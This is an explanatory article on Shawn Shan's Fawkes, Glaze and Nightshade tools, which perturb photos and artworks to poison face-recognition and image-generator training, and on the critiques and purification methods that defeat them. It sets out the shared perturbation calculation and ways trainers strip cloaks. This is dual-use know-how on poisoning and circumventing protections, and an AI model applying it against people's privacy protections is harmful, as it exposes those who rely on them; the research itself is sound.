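# Shawn Shan's protective perturbations: Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade

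## Background: from fooling a finished model to altering its training data

Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade are programs that slightly change an image before its owner posts it online. A person can hardly see the change, but an artificial intelligence (AI) model that later trains on the image learns something false. Fawkes (2020) alters photographs of faces and is meant to keep face-recognition models from identifying the person in them. Glaze (2023) alters artworks and is meant to stop image generators from copying the artist's style. Nightshade (preprint 2023, conference paper 2024) is meant to damage the generator itself, so that a request for a dog may produce a cat.

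All three came from the University of Chicago lab of Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, who signs papers as Haitao Zheng. Shan joined the lab as an undergraduate, began Fawkes in his senior year, and developed Glaze and Nightshade as a doctoral student, according to Claire Fu's profile for the university. His Dartmouth page now lists him as an assistant professor of computer science.

Shan built all three tools with collaborators. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) lists Shan and Emily Wenger as first authors with equal contribution, alongside Jiayun Zhang, Huiying Li and the two advisers. Wenger also worked on *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), with Jenna Cryan and Rana Hanocka joining the team. Wenxin Ding, Josephine Passananti and Stanley Wu joined for *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023).

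Trainers, the companies and individuals who collect images and build models with them, seldom ask permission first. The face-search company Clearview AI copied more than three billion photos from social media, and one popular dataset for image generators links to more than five billion pictures. Altering an image needs no one's cooperation, and Shan (2025), in the doctoral dissertation *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, finds each of the other remedies inadequate. Website owners can publish a file asking crawlers to stay away, but many crawlers ignore it, and it doesn't protect copies elsewhere. Lawsuits and legislation take years and apply only within national borders. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that nobody can single out one person's data, but it works only if the trainer chooses to use it, and even then a model can still pick up an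 artist's style.

### Feature space, perturbations and transferability

*SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools against face recognition, describes how a modern system identifies a face. Software first finds and crops the face. A feature extractor, a neural network usually trained on millions of labelled faces, then turns the crop into a list of numbers, which is the image's position in feature space. A good extractor puts photos of the same person close together and photos of different people far apart. To identify an unknown face, the system computes its position and looks for a sufficiently close match among the people on file.

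Suppose an extractor turned each photo into only two numbers (real ones produce many more). Photos of Alice land near (2, 1), photos of Bob near (3, 2) and photos of Tom near (9, 9). Alice now alters the photos she posts so that they land near (9, 8), although they look the same to her friends. A trainer who scrapes them builds a model that places Alice near (9, 8). Later, a street camera takes an ordinary picture of her. It lands at (2, 1), where the closest label is Bob's, so the system identifies her as Bob. Tom need not be in the trainer's collection, since his photos only gave Alice a direction in which to move hers. But the collection does need someone like Bob, because in a model that covers very few people, Alice's old position may still be closer to her own label than to anyone else's.

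A change too small to see can move a photo this far because it adjusts so many values at once. A colour image 224 pixels square, the format of the Fawkes test images, contains about 150,000 colour values. Software can calculate whether raising or lowering each value slightly would push the extractor's output in the wanted direction, then shift them all a little. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out because its changes push the output in different directions. The computed change is called a perturbation, or a cloak in the Fawkes and Glaze papers.

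This calculation requires an extractor, and the user, the person who alters images to protect them, seldom knows which one the trainer has. The method therefore depends on transferability, the tendency of a perturbation computed on one model to work on another. In the Fawkes paper, Shan and colleagues attribute this to similar weaknesses in models built for similar tasks, even when their designs and training data differ. It also helps a little that training a face extractor is expensive and that, as Wenger and colleagues note, many companies and government agencies buy or license one.

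Perturbations do not always transfer between models, though. The Fawkes team reports that an earlier method of corrupting training images transferred to a second model only 30% of the time, even when both models had learned from the same data. When the team tested its own first cloaks on a different extractor, the cloaks moved a face only slightly towards its target. To improve transfer, the team computed cloaks on an extractor it had trained further on perturbed images so that it was less sensitive to small changes. A perturbation that still affects such an extractor is more likely to exploit patterns that many models share.

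### Evasion and data poisoning

Evasion alters an input to a model that has already been trained, and researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Data poisoning alters the training data, so that the model later makes errors on unaltered inputs.

Much of the early work on escaping face recognition tried to fool a finished model. Sharif and colleagues printed patterned glasses that made a system mistake the wearer for someone else, and Komkov and Petiushko designed a hat sticker that made recognition less likely. The Fawkes paper rejects this approach because the accessories are conspicuous and impractical for daily life, and because computing the pattern requires full access to the exact model doing the tracking, so a trainer can break the protection by updating that model.

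I would be wrong to take both reasons at face value.

The first claim has held up because, as Wenger and colleagues point out, a person would have to wear the glasses wherever a camera might be. The second is too broad. Their survey lists the hat sticker as needing full access to the model, but the glasses as working with or without it. It counts only seven of 30 proposals as assuming full access. Shan and Wenger co-wrote both papers, so the later one in effect corrects the earlier.

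A better argument for data poisoning is that a model that has learned the wrong position for Alice will fail on every ordinary photo of her, whereas evasion protects only one appearance before one camera. Evasion's one real advantage is that it works even if the trainer already has unaltered pictures of her. Those pictures make data poisoning harder because they move the learned position back towards the correct one.

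Existing poisoning methods did not fit the purpose either. A user can change what a photo contains but cannot control the name a trainer attaches to it. Researchers call poisoning under this restriction "clean-label". Earlier clean-label attacks made a model misclassify a single image chosen in advance, whereas Fawkes had to make it misclassify any future photo of a person.

The move from evasion to data poisoning therefore came with Fawkes, and Glaze and Nightshade are also poisoning methods. In the survey's terms, the glasses and the hat act on the query image, the unknown face that a system has to name, while Fawkes acts on the reference images, the labelled photos from which the system knows a person. Fawkes can work without corrupting the extractor itself. Researchers use the labels differently. *LowKey* (2021), which introduces a rival program that also alters photos before posting,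 describes its own method as evasion and Fawkes as data poisoning. The relevant distinction here is timing, and both programs act before the trainer has built anything from the photos. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction for Glaze and Nightshade. A classic adversarial example is fitted to one fixed classifier and one decision, whereas these tools have to affect the future training of models whose design the user cannot know.

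The aim also changed between Glaze and Nightshade. Glaze protects an artist's personal style by interfering with fine-tuning, the further training of a general image generator (the base model) on a few images, typically 10 to 20 works by one artist. It relies on most of those works being cloaked. Nightshade is meant to make scraping costly for the trainer by targeting the base model itself, which affects everyone who uses that model.

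Shan had earlier worked on the opposite problem, protecting models from manipulated inputs. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) planted weaknesses in a model as bait. Software searching for an adversarial example would tend to find the bait first and produce an input with a recognisable signature. Carlini (2020) defeated the baseline version in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, and the team amended it. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* started from a long record of failed attempts to make models robust. Those failures are a problem for a model's owner but useful to someone who wants a model to fail, and Shan's dissertation presents the three tools as this reversal. The idea has since spread widely enough to have its own survey, *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026).

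### What the user and the trainer can do

The three papers have broadly the same threat model, the set of assumptions about what each side knows and can do. The user has limited resources and a publicly available feature extractor, and alters images before posting them. The trainer scrapes public images and has plenty of computing power. The user has no access to the trainer's system, and the altered images must still serve their ordinary purpose, for example as holiday photos or portfolio pieces.

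The Fawkes and Glaze papers assume the user has a laptop. The Nightshade paper requires an open-source image generator but does not specify a machine. The laptop assumption was somewhat optimistic for Glaze, which took 7.3 minutes to process one picture on an ordinary processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on a powerful graphics card. Fu reports that the team added a web version after finding that many artists' computers might not run the program.

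The three tools share an outline but assume quite different trainers. The Fawkes trainer wants to recognise very many people and has no special interest in the user. The Fawkes paper notes that anyone who wants to follow one particular person could hire a private investigator. The Glaze trainer has picked out one artist and may work hard to remove the protection. The Nightshade trainer is gathering pictures of everything, and the user can add only a small number of altered ones.

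These assumptions mostly leave out time, but *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) argues that a trainer can keep the altered photos and wait for a better model.

### The shared calculation

With small differences in notation, all three programs solve the same problem for each image:

minimise over d:  ‖F(x + d) − F(t)‖² + α · max(V(d) − p, 0)

Here x is the original image and d is the perturbation, so x + d is the picture that the user posts. F is the feature extractor available to the user, and t is a target image that x + d should resemble in feature space. The first term is the squared distance between x + d and t in that space. In the example above, the squared distance from Tom's photo at (9, 9) is 49 + 64 = 113 for Alice's original photo at (2, 1) and 1 for her altered photo at (9, 8).

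The second term limits how visible the change is. V(d) is the visible size of the perturbation, p is the perturbation budget, and α sets the weight of the penalty for exceeding that budget. With a budget of 0.007, a perturbation of visible size 0.005 adds no penalty, while one of 0.010 adds 0.003 times α. Fawkes measures visible size with DSSIM, an index of structural difference between two images, and uses a budget of 0.007 in its main tests. Glaze and Nightshade use LPIPS, which estimates perceived difference with a neural network, and their standard budgets are 0.05 and 0.07 respectively. Because the two scales are different, Glaze and Nightshade do not necessarily alter pictures more visibly than Fawkes, even though their budgets are larger numbers.

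The program finds d by repeated small corrections. At each step, it computes the total and adjusts the colour values to lower it. The Fawkes experiments used 1,000 steps per image, and the Glaze and Nightshade experiments used 500. Each image gets its own perturbation, so a trainer has no shared pattern to look for and subtract.

Shan and colleagues first wrote the Fawkes problem without a target, searching for the cloak that moves a photo's features as far as possible from their original position. They added a target because it makes the search faster and because a trainer could easily detect photos with extreme features as outliers. The tools differ mainly in the target t, which is a photo of a very dissimilar person for Fawkes, the same artwork redone in another style for Glaze, and a generated picture of an unrelated concept for Nightshade.

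## 2020 to 2022: Fawkes and the problem of moving first

Shan, Wenger and their collaborators released Fawkes in July 2020, and by April 2021 people had downloaded it more than 500,000 times. The program does two of the three steps needed to protect a set of photos, and the user has to do the third.

The program starts by looking for someone who does not resemble the user. It draws random candidates from a public collection of labelled faces and averages the feature-space positions of each candidate's photos to get a centre, C. It then chooses the target like this:

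target = the candidate k with the largest value of  min over x of ‖F(x) − C_k‖

Here x runs over the user's photos and F is the feature extractor, so a candidate's score is the distance from their centre to the user's closest photo. Using the closest photo instead of the average rules out anyone the user resembles in only one or two pictures.

Next, the program pairs each of the user's photos with a random photo of the target and computes a separate cloak for each pair, using the calculation that all three tools share. The user then has to keep uncloaked photos of herself off the internet. Shan and colleagues suggest removing name tags from friends' pictures, but concede that a third party can sometimes restore the names by comparing friend lists.

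### Where the user's real face goes

The result for a clean photo of the user depends on how the trainer's system assigns names. Shan and colleagues designed Fawkes for a trainer who adds a small classifier on top of the extractor. Training the classifier divides feature space into one region per name, with borders between the clusters of training photos. Alice's region forms around her cloaked photos, so her clean photos fall inside Bob's region. A model of very few people may not include anyone like Bob. On PubFig, a dataset of public figures, protection rose from 68% with two people in the model to over 99% with more than six.

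Large face-search systems usually identify a new photo by finding the closest reference photo, a method called nearest-neighbour search, without training on the cloaked photos. The cloak misplaces Alice's reference entry, so a search for her finds Bob's entry, or nothing if the system requires a minimum similarity. But a search needs only one correctly placed photo of Alice to succeed.

### The first tests

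Shan and colleagues measured a protection success rate, the share of a user's clean photos that the trainer's model misidentifies. It was 100% when the user and the trainer had the same extractor. With different extractors, it ranged from 95% to 100% if the user computed the cloaks on a robust extractor, one with extra training on perturbed images.

The team also tested Fawkes on three commercial services. They took 82 photos of one co-author, enrolled 50 as labelled references and used the other 32, unaltered, as test queries. Cloaking the references with an ordinary extractor protected 100% of the queries on Microsoft's Azure Face, 34% on Amazon's Rekognition and none on Face++, a Chinese service. Cloaking them with a robust extractor protected 100% on all three.

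The Rekognition result is encouraging because the cloaks worked on a kind of system the team had not built them for. Amazon's service compares photos by similarity and does not train a classifier. But all of these figures come from one person's face. Even if the 32 photos counted as independent trials, 32 successes would be compatible with a true recognition rate of up to about 9%, and results may differ for other people's faces.

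Protection also depended on the user cloaking her photos consistently. When more than 15% of her photos in the training set were uncloaked, the protection rate fell below 39%, even though the user and the trainer shared a feature extractor, which helps the user. Someone with 100 photos online would pass that threshold with 16 uncloaked ones, and these could include photos posted by friends, employers or newspapers.

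Shan and colleagues propose a decoy account as a remedy. The user opens a second account under another name and fills it with pictures of a different face, cloaked so that the features an extractor computes from them are close to those of her real face. A recognition model can then match her clean photos to the wrong name. With one decoy account, protection stayed above 87% as long as clean photos made up less than 31% of the total. When the decoy pictures had to work against four possible extractors at once, protection was 65%.

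A trainer can also make the extractor less sensitive to cloaks. When the team gave the trainer an extractor with 20 rounds of robust training and the user one with only three, protection dropped to 64%. Raising the perturbation budget above 0.01 brought protection back to 100% but made the cloaks more visible. However, the user has to choose that budget before posting, when she cannot know how robust the trainer's next extractor will be.

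### A game in rounds

Evani Radiya-Dixit, Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr based their critique of Fawkes and LowKey on this order of moves. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, they argue that earlier work treated the contest as a single round, in which the user alters her photos, the trainer builds a model and someone checks whether the model recognises her. They instead describe a game with many rounds, because people keep posting photos and trainers keep scraping them.

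In each round, the user posts new photos altered with the best tool she has. The trainer adds them to everything collected so far and may change the training method. Suppose that in round five the trainer finds a method that resists all the cloaks used up to round three. The trainer can then build the model from the photos of rounds one to three and ignore the rest. Even if the user has a much better cloak by then, it does not help her, because a model trained on the old photos can still recognize her face. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the common picture of an arms race, in which each side answers the other's latest improvement, because the trainer can apply a new method to every photo already collected and the user cannot go back and improve the cloaks on them.

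This is the first-mover problem. It does not arise in the same way for evasion, where the trainer has to commit first. Tramèr told the Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, that a traveller who knows an airport uses face recognition, for example, can arrive each year with a better mask. But this advantage holds only for decisions made on the spot. Wenger and colleagues note that operators often add query photos to their reference databases. An operator who keeps the footage can also run a newer model on the old mask later.

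### Trainers who adapt and trainers who wait

The trainer can exploit the last move in two ways. The first is to study the user's tool, as an adaptive trainer does. Ordinary people can use Fawkes only if it is public, so the trainer can also run it on photos of known people and train an extractor to place each person's cloaked and clean photos close together. This is easier than making a model robust in general, because the cloaks on the scraped photos can no longer change in response.

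A trainer who waits, whom Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call "oblivious", doesn't need to know that Fawkes exists. The trainer keeps the photos and processes them again with a better feature extractor when one appears.

To test both, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used FaceScrub, a dataset of more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They put 70% of each person's pictures in the scraped collection and kept the rest as clean test photos. In each run, they treated one celebrity as the user and altered all of that person's scraped pictures at the tool's strongest setting. They averaged the results over 20 different users.

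The tools worked fairly well against a standard extractor with nearest-neighbour search. The system misidentified users in 55% to 77% of test photos, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people who had not altered their photos. The Fawkes paper reported 95% to 100%, and the search method explains part of the gap. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of a fixed extractor, as Shan and colleagues had done, the error rate rose to at least 93% for both Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey.

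The adaptive trainer removed the protection. The researchers took an extractor that came with Fawkes and fine-tuned it for 500 steps on clean and altered pictures of 265 other celebrities. Afterwards, the system made no more errors on the protected users than on the average person. The researchers also trained a detector that told altered photos from clean ones with 99.8% accuracy, which could expose Fawkes users to extra attention from the police.

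*Oriole* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a more roundabout adaptation. The trainer takes leaked clean photos of the user, cloaks each one towards several possible targets and trains the model on the results under the user's real name. Every query photo is then cloaked with Fawkes before it reaches the model, so that the model matches it to those cloaked examples. The method requires clean photos, and a trainer who has some could often simply use them as reference photos.

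The waiting trainer's success depended on the version of Fawkes. Version 0.3, the original release, substantially raised the error only on the extractor used to compute its cloaks. Version 1.0, from April 2021, computed them on a newer extractor, Celeb1M. It caused 100% error on Celeb1M and also worked on several older extractors. It failed against MagFace, a face extractor published in March 2021, and against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general model of images and text, that the researchers had fine-tuned on faces.

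When a user cloaked half of her photos with version 0.3 and, after the update, the other half with version 1.0, Celeb1M misidentified her only 6% of the time. It would have misidentified her every time if she had used version 1.0 throughout. The old cloaks barely affect Celeb1M, and the update can't change photos the trainer already has, so half of her reference entries sit close to her real position. In the two-number example, her new photos might be at (9, 8) but her old ones at (2.3, 1.2), and a street photo at (2, 1) is much closer to the old ones than to Bob at (3, 2).

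### How well the assumptions hold

The argument depends on faces changing slowly, trainers keeping their copies, newer models resisting older cloaks, and trainers caring enough to act.

The point about faces is hard to dispute, since a system can reliably recognise a person of 30 from photos taken at 20. Wenger and colleagues list the permanence of faces among the main obstacles for every tool of this kind, though the assumption is presumably weaker for young children. Trainers also have a reason to keep copies of photos, since a company like Clearview AI sells searches of its collection. The argument would no longer hold if a law forced them to delete scraped photos, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues themselves conclude that people need legislation.

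The evidence that cloaks decay with time is weaker than the paper suggests. MagFace and CLIP both came out before Fawkes 1.0, so its failure against them shows poor transfer to models that already existed. Version 0.3 did fail against later models, but it also failed against older ones. Better evidence comes from object recognition. The researchers perturbed images to fool four models from 2015 or earlier, which cut those models' top-five accuracy (how often the right answer is among a model's top five guesses) from 93% to 0%. On the same images, a model from December 2015 scored 36% and one from October 2020 scored 86%. Newer models weren't always better, as one from May 2019 scored only 61% when one from a year earlier had scored 79%. But this unevenness doesn't protect users, because a trainer can choose whichever model works best.

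The most doubtful assumption is that trainers who would have to adapt care enough to do so. Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) report in *AuraMask* that few people regularly use such tools, partly because the visible alterations clash with how they want to look online. A trainer might not accept lower accuracy for everyone else to recognise this small group. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues answer that the trainer can run two extractors, using the robust one only when the more accurate one finds no close match. In their tests, this sent fewer than 2% of clean photos through both and did not reduce accuracy. A trainer who waits does not need to care, because a routine upgrade has the same effect as adapting.

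Even a perfect cloak would come too late for most people, who already have clean photos online. A trainer could build the reference database using only pictures posted before the first cloaking tools appeared. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also found that a single clean photo among altered ones was enough to break the protection. This is much stricter than the 15% threshold in the Fawkes paper, and it fits how nearest-neighbour search works.

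An adaptive trainer learns from cloaks made for other people, so a tool that gave each user secret randomness might stop that learning from working on their photos. Nobody had built such a tool, and designing one was an open problem. Fawkes 1.0 did add randomness by varying which model computes the cloak, according to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), but the adaptive trainer beat that version too. Even secret randomness would not stop a trainer who waits.

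### The Fawkes team's reply and later tests

Shan and colleagues had already conceded much of this in the Fawkes paper, writing that a later workaround could expose photos already cloaked and that they were "under no illusion" that their system was future-proof. Zhao was more optimistic when he spoke to UChicago CS, the computer science department's news service, in 2020. He expected short-term countermeasures but thought tools like Fawkes would keep "a significant role" in the long run.

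Wenger and Shan answered Tramèr's criticism in the Chicago Maroon. They agreed that a new recognition model could always overcome their latest cloak, but said they were "increasing the costs" for anyone who wanted to recognise people. This argument is somewhat convincing for a company that would otherwise do nothing about cloaks. It is weak for the adaptive trainer, who needed only 500 steps of fine-tuning, and fails for one who was going to upgrade anyway.

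In their survey, Wenger and colleagues, including Shan and Zhao, accept the core of the critique. They find that no existing tool gives lasting protection, and that a trainer with a cloaked photo can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. They still consider corrupting reference databases promising, and suggest that online platforms could do the cloaking, since a platform can also alter the pictures that a user's friends post. This would help with stray clean photos but would not solve the first-mover problem, because platforms, like users, cannot change copies that scrapers have already taken.

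More recent tests are also unfavourable. In *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried Fawkes at its middle setting, along with two other tools, on Amazon's service and Face++. Most of the altered faces still scored above the services' thresholds for a match. Wang and colleagues blame updates to the services, but they compared each photo with its own protected copy, whereas Shan and colleagues' 2020 test matched different photos of the same person. A photo and its altered copy share the same pose and lighting, which makes a match easier. The results show that Fawkes now gives weak protection on these services, but not how much of the decline comes from the updates.

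Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found that most recent studies of such tools feed the recogniser the whole photo or a rough crop, whereas real systems detect a face, rotate it into a standard position and crop it. Putting the same altered photos through a realistic process reduced one standard method's measured protection by 56%. Their survey of 13 methods does not include Fawkes, but the finding bears on the experiments by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, who used faces that were already aligned and cropped. Those experiments did not test whether the cloaks still worked after an unfamiliar cropping process, so the results may overstate the tools' protection.

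Lagogiannis and colleagues defend a more modest aim. They see altering photos as a way to evade or obstruct recognition or to buy time, not as permanent protection. A delay can protect someone from a stalker who wants to identify her tonight, even if next year's model could do it. But she can count on that delay only if the cloak works on the system the stalker is using, and she usually can't check.

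For this reason, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think Fawkes can leave people worse off. Someone who cares about privacy and trusts the cloak might post photos she would otherwise have kept offline. They call this a false sense of security. They did not measure how many people behave this way, and the number may be small if few people use the tools regularly. Wenger told the Chicago Maroon that press coverage had inflated expectations and that people wrote to ask why Fawkes did not solve all their problems. Years after the launch, BGR still recommended it to readers worried about being identified from their public photos, in *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*.

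## 2022 to 2025: Glaze and the imitation of artists' styles

Kim Van Deun, a digital fantasy artist who had heard about the lab's work against face recognition, emailed Zhao to ask whether something similar could protect art. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*, Zhao did not see why art needed protection until some months later, when he learned that Van Deun had meant protection from image generators. He wrote back in the autumn of 2022 and appeared at an online town hall of the Concept Art Association. The lab started work on Glaze that December and released it in March 2023.

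The artists worried about style mimicry, the use of a generator to make new pictures in one person's style. The simplest method is to put the artist's name in the prompt, but this works only for artists with many pictures in the generator's training data. To mimic anyone else, a person can fine-tune a base model on the artist's work. Shan and colleagues report that 20 works are enough and that fine-tuning takes about 18 minutes on a cheap graphics card. In their tests, they captioned each picture with a program and added the artist's name, as in "mountain range by Vincent van Gogh". During fine-tuning, the model learns to associate that name with whatever the pictures have in common. It can then apply the artist's style to subjects the artist never painted.

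More than 1,100 artists answered the team's first survey, and 77% of them judged such imitations successful or very successful. Of those who posted work online, 53% had already removed or reduced it, or expected to. Many of these artists post their work to attract commissions, so taking it down costs them income.

### Why Fawkes did not work on art

A face extractor's features mainly need to capture what distinguishes one person from another. An image generator's features also record which objects are in the picture, where they are and what colour they are, because the decoder has to rebuild the whole picture from those features.

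Fawkes pushes all of an image's features towards the target at once. On a painting, it would use much of the perturbation budget to alter the subject, such as a castle or a tree, when the artist only wants to hide her style. When Shan and colleagues tried Fawkes and LowKey on artworks, both protected them poorly, even with highly visible cloaks.

The cloak therefore had to act on style alone, but style has no mathematical definition. Impressionism is probably more about colour and cubism more about shape, and one artist's style can vary from picture to picture. Glaze avoids the need for a definition by comparing two versions of the same picture.

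### Moving only the style

The program first chooses a target style. It computes the centre of the user's own works in feature space and the centre of each candidate style. In the tests, the candidates came from a list of 1,119. It ranks the candidates by distance from the user's centre and picks one at random between the 50th and 75th percentiles, whereas Fawkes picks the most distant candidate. A style too close to the user's would make little visible difference, since many people can't tell Fauvism from Impressionism. The upper limit is there because a very distant style would add too much visual noise to the artwork, according to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*. Protection is strongest if the artist keeps the same target for every work.

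Next, Glaze uses an image generator to redo the artwork in the target style, keeping the subject and layout roughly the same. The artist never posts this style-transferred copy. The cloak then moves the original's features towards those of the copy, using the calculation that all three tools share.

Suppose an extractor gave each picture one number for its subject and one for its style, though real features don't separate this cleanly. A charcoal portrait might be at (4, 1) and its copy in the target style at (4, 9), so the cloak would only need to change the style number. If Glaze had instead used a landscape in the target style, at (9, 9), the cloak would also have had to change the subject number by 5.

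The captioning program still described cloaked pictures correctly, which suggests that the cloaks did leave the content mostly alone.

### What the artists judged

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on 195 historical painters and four working artists, who supplied private pictures that were not in any public dataset. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, then the latest version of a popular open image generator, on works cloaked with a perturbation budget of 0.05. For 13 of the artists, they showed survey participants four imitations beside four originals and asked how well the protection had worked. The protection success rate is the share of participants who answered "successful" or "very successful".

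With Glaze, the protection success rate was 94.3% for working artists and 93.3% for historical ones, compared with 4.6% and 4.2% when the model had trained on uncloaked works. It stayed above 90% when the Glaze user and the model's trainer used different feature extractors. It was about 92% on scenario.gg, a commercial service that imitates a style from uploaded pictures using a method unknown to the team.

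More than 92% of the artists were willing to post works cloaked at this strength. About a third would have accepted a budget of 0.2, which leaves plainly visible marks, but this fourfold increase raised the success rate by less than three points.

Glaze also seemed to tolerate uncloaked pictures in the training set much better than Fawkes. When only a quarter of the works were cloaked, raters still judged the protection successful 87.2% of the time. The team points out that many artists post enough new work to bring their cloaked share to roughly that level within a year or so.

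This offers limited reassurance, because it assumes that the trainer uses old and new works together. Someone who needs only 20 pictures can take them all from the period before March 2023, when no cloaked works existed. In the team's test, software detected only about half of the cloaked works, but a trainer who has the upload dates doesn't need such software. Shan and colleagues concede that a trainer can imitate established artists from their older work alone.

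### Why a weakened cloak might still be enough

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had defeated Fawkes's cloaks by training an extractor on cloaked examples, and the Glaze team had to answer that critique. The team argues that a generator fails differently from a face-recognition system.

A recognition system chooses from a fixed set of names. If adaptive training pulls Alice's cloaked photos most of the way back to her real position, the nearest name is hers again and the rest of the cloak has no effect. A generator's output is continuous, so any remaining shift in the features changes the picture. In the two-number example, suppose the cloaks taught the model a style of 5 instead of 1, and adaptive training brought it down to 2. The model would still paint at 2, a blend of the artist's style and the target, such as a realist portrait with some of Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes. *StyleGuard* (2025),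 which introduces a rival tool, reports a similar mixture of styles from its own re-implementation of Glaze.

Continuity alone shows only that a weakened cloak has some effect, which people might not notice at a style of 1.1. The argument therefore also depends on the trainer being fussy, and Shan and colleagues say that an imitation is useless unless it is good as well as similar.

Their test partly supports this. They gave the trainer Glaze and trained the model on cloaked works, and the artists' success rating stayed above 88.7%. With more of this training, the target style faded from the imitations, but the pictures also got worse, and the artists counted bad pictures as successful protection. Part of the score therefore reflects the trainer's damage to the model. A trainer who could remove most of the cloak while keeping the pictures good would overcome both halves of the argument.

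### The dispute over IMPRESS

Purification is an attempt to remove the perturbation from an altered image before a model is trained on it. The Glaze paper tested some simple versions, and the protection's success rate, as rated by artists, never fell below 85%. In late 2023 another research group published IMPRESS, a purification method designed to counter tools like Glaze, and reported that it restored style mimicry.

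Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, ran the other group's code and disagreed. That group had tested IMPRESS mainly on painters like Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the base model already knew before fine-tuning, so it could imitate them without recovering much from the purified pictures. Imitations of works by Van Deun and Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who had helped with Glaze, contained many flaws. IMPRESS also did badly on smooth painting styles, and it blurred pictures that had never been cloaked.

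They also objected to the scoring. An automatic classifier had judged whether each imitation belonged to the right genre, and even a very bad cubist painting can be classified as cubism. The objection is fair, although the Glaze paper had used the same kind of score alongside ratings from artists. The team says it dropped the measure with version 1.1 in October 2023.

The point about famous painters also applies to Glaze's evaluation, where nine of the 13 artists whom participants rated were historical. In the paper's results, Glaze protected them almost as well as the living artists. Yet the team, which distributes the tool as the Glaze Project, now tells users that Glaze has less effect, or none, on styles that newer base models have already learned, such as Van Gogh's.

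The reply offers little evidence about living artists, since it shows example pictures from only two of them and has no ratings. It established that nobody had shown IMPRESS to work for the people Glaze was meant for, but it left open whether a better purification method would.

In the reply, Shan and colleagues also suggest that a Glaze cloak might count as a technical measure that controls access to a work. US copyright law prohibits circumventing such measures, so if a court agreed, removing a cloak could be illegal even if it was easy.

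### The test by Hönig and colleagues

Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr (2024) tested Glaze 1.1.1 and two similar tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. Carlini and Tramèr had also worked on the critique of Fawkes. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 works by each of five historical and five contemporary artists, after protecting all the works at the strongest settings.

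For each of ten prompts, they then paired an imitation learned from protected works with one learned from the same artist's unprotected works. Five crowd workers judged each pair, choosing the better picture in one study and the one closer to the artist's style in another. The score is the share of votes for the imitation learned from protected works, averaged over the two questions. A score of 50% means that protection makes no difference, and a score near 0% means that it spoils the imitation almost every time.

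With an ordinary fine-tuning script and no attempt to remove the cloaks, the score for Glaze was about 30%. With the best single purification method, the median artist's score was about 40%. That method was a small variation on one the Glaze paper had tested and found ineffective.

When the best result from four methods was chosen for each prompt, imitations trained on protected art matched or beat those trained on unprotected art for most artists. This comparison favors the trainer, who gets four attempts against one for the unprotected version, but a real trainer could also try several methods and keep the best picture.

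The 40% figure means that crowd workers preferred the imitation of protected art in 40% of votes, when chance would give 50%. It doesn't measure how much of the protection purification removed. Each artist's score comes from only ten prompts, so 40% for one artist is hard to distinguish from 50%. The study answers one objection from the IMPRESS exchange, since the best single method scored similarly for contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%).

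### Why the two studies disagree

Hönig and colleagues estimate that the ratings in the Glaze paper would correspond to a score of at most 10% on their scale. An imitation of protected art should beat an imitation of unprotected art only if the first succeeded, which happened about 6% of the time, or the second failed, which happened about 4% of the time. In their own test, the score was 30% before they tried to remove the protection.

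Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the fine-tuning script. The cloaks worked with the script that the Glaze team shared, but much less well with a standard public script that nobody had designed to defeat them. This is a serious weakness because artists can't choose which script a trainer uses. But Hönig and colleagues show the difference with example pictures rather than ratings, so it is hard to say how much of the gap the script explains. Glaze's result on scenario.gg is some evidence against their explanation, since the cloaks worked in a set-up that the Glaze team had not chosen. However, that service produced weaker imitations of unprotected art, so it was an easier test.

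Participants in the studies also answered different questions. An artist who sees four imitations beside four originals can reject all the imitations as failures, but a crowd worker choosing between two poor imitations must still pick one, and may pick the protected version. Careless votes would also pull the score towards 50%, although Hönig and colleagues filtered out low-quality answers. Even if one vote in five were random, a score of 30% would still mean 25% among the attentive voters.

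In their reply to IMPRESS, Shan and colleagues argued that ordinary crowd workers often lack the expertise to tell whether an imitation has succeeded. Hönig and colleagues wanted to recruit artists as judges, but most of those they approached were reluctant to take part in a study that might expose the tools' limits. Hönig's team argues that lay people's judgments matter anyway because lay people are potential buyers.

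This seems right for lost commissions. Several artists in the Glaze survey said they could spot differences between an imitation and the real thing but doubted the public would. Artists are better judges of whether a model has captured what they regard as their own style, which is also part of the harm they describe. However, the Glaze study recruited its artists through professional networks that were campaigning against style mimicry, and the artists knew they were rating a protective tool.

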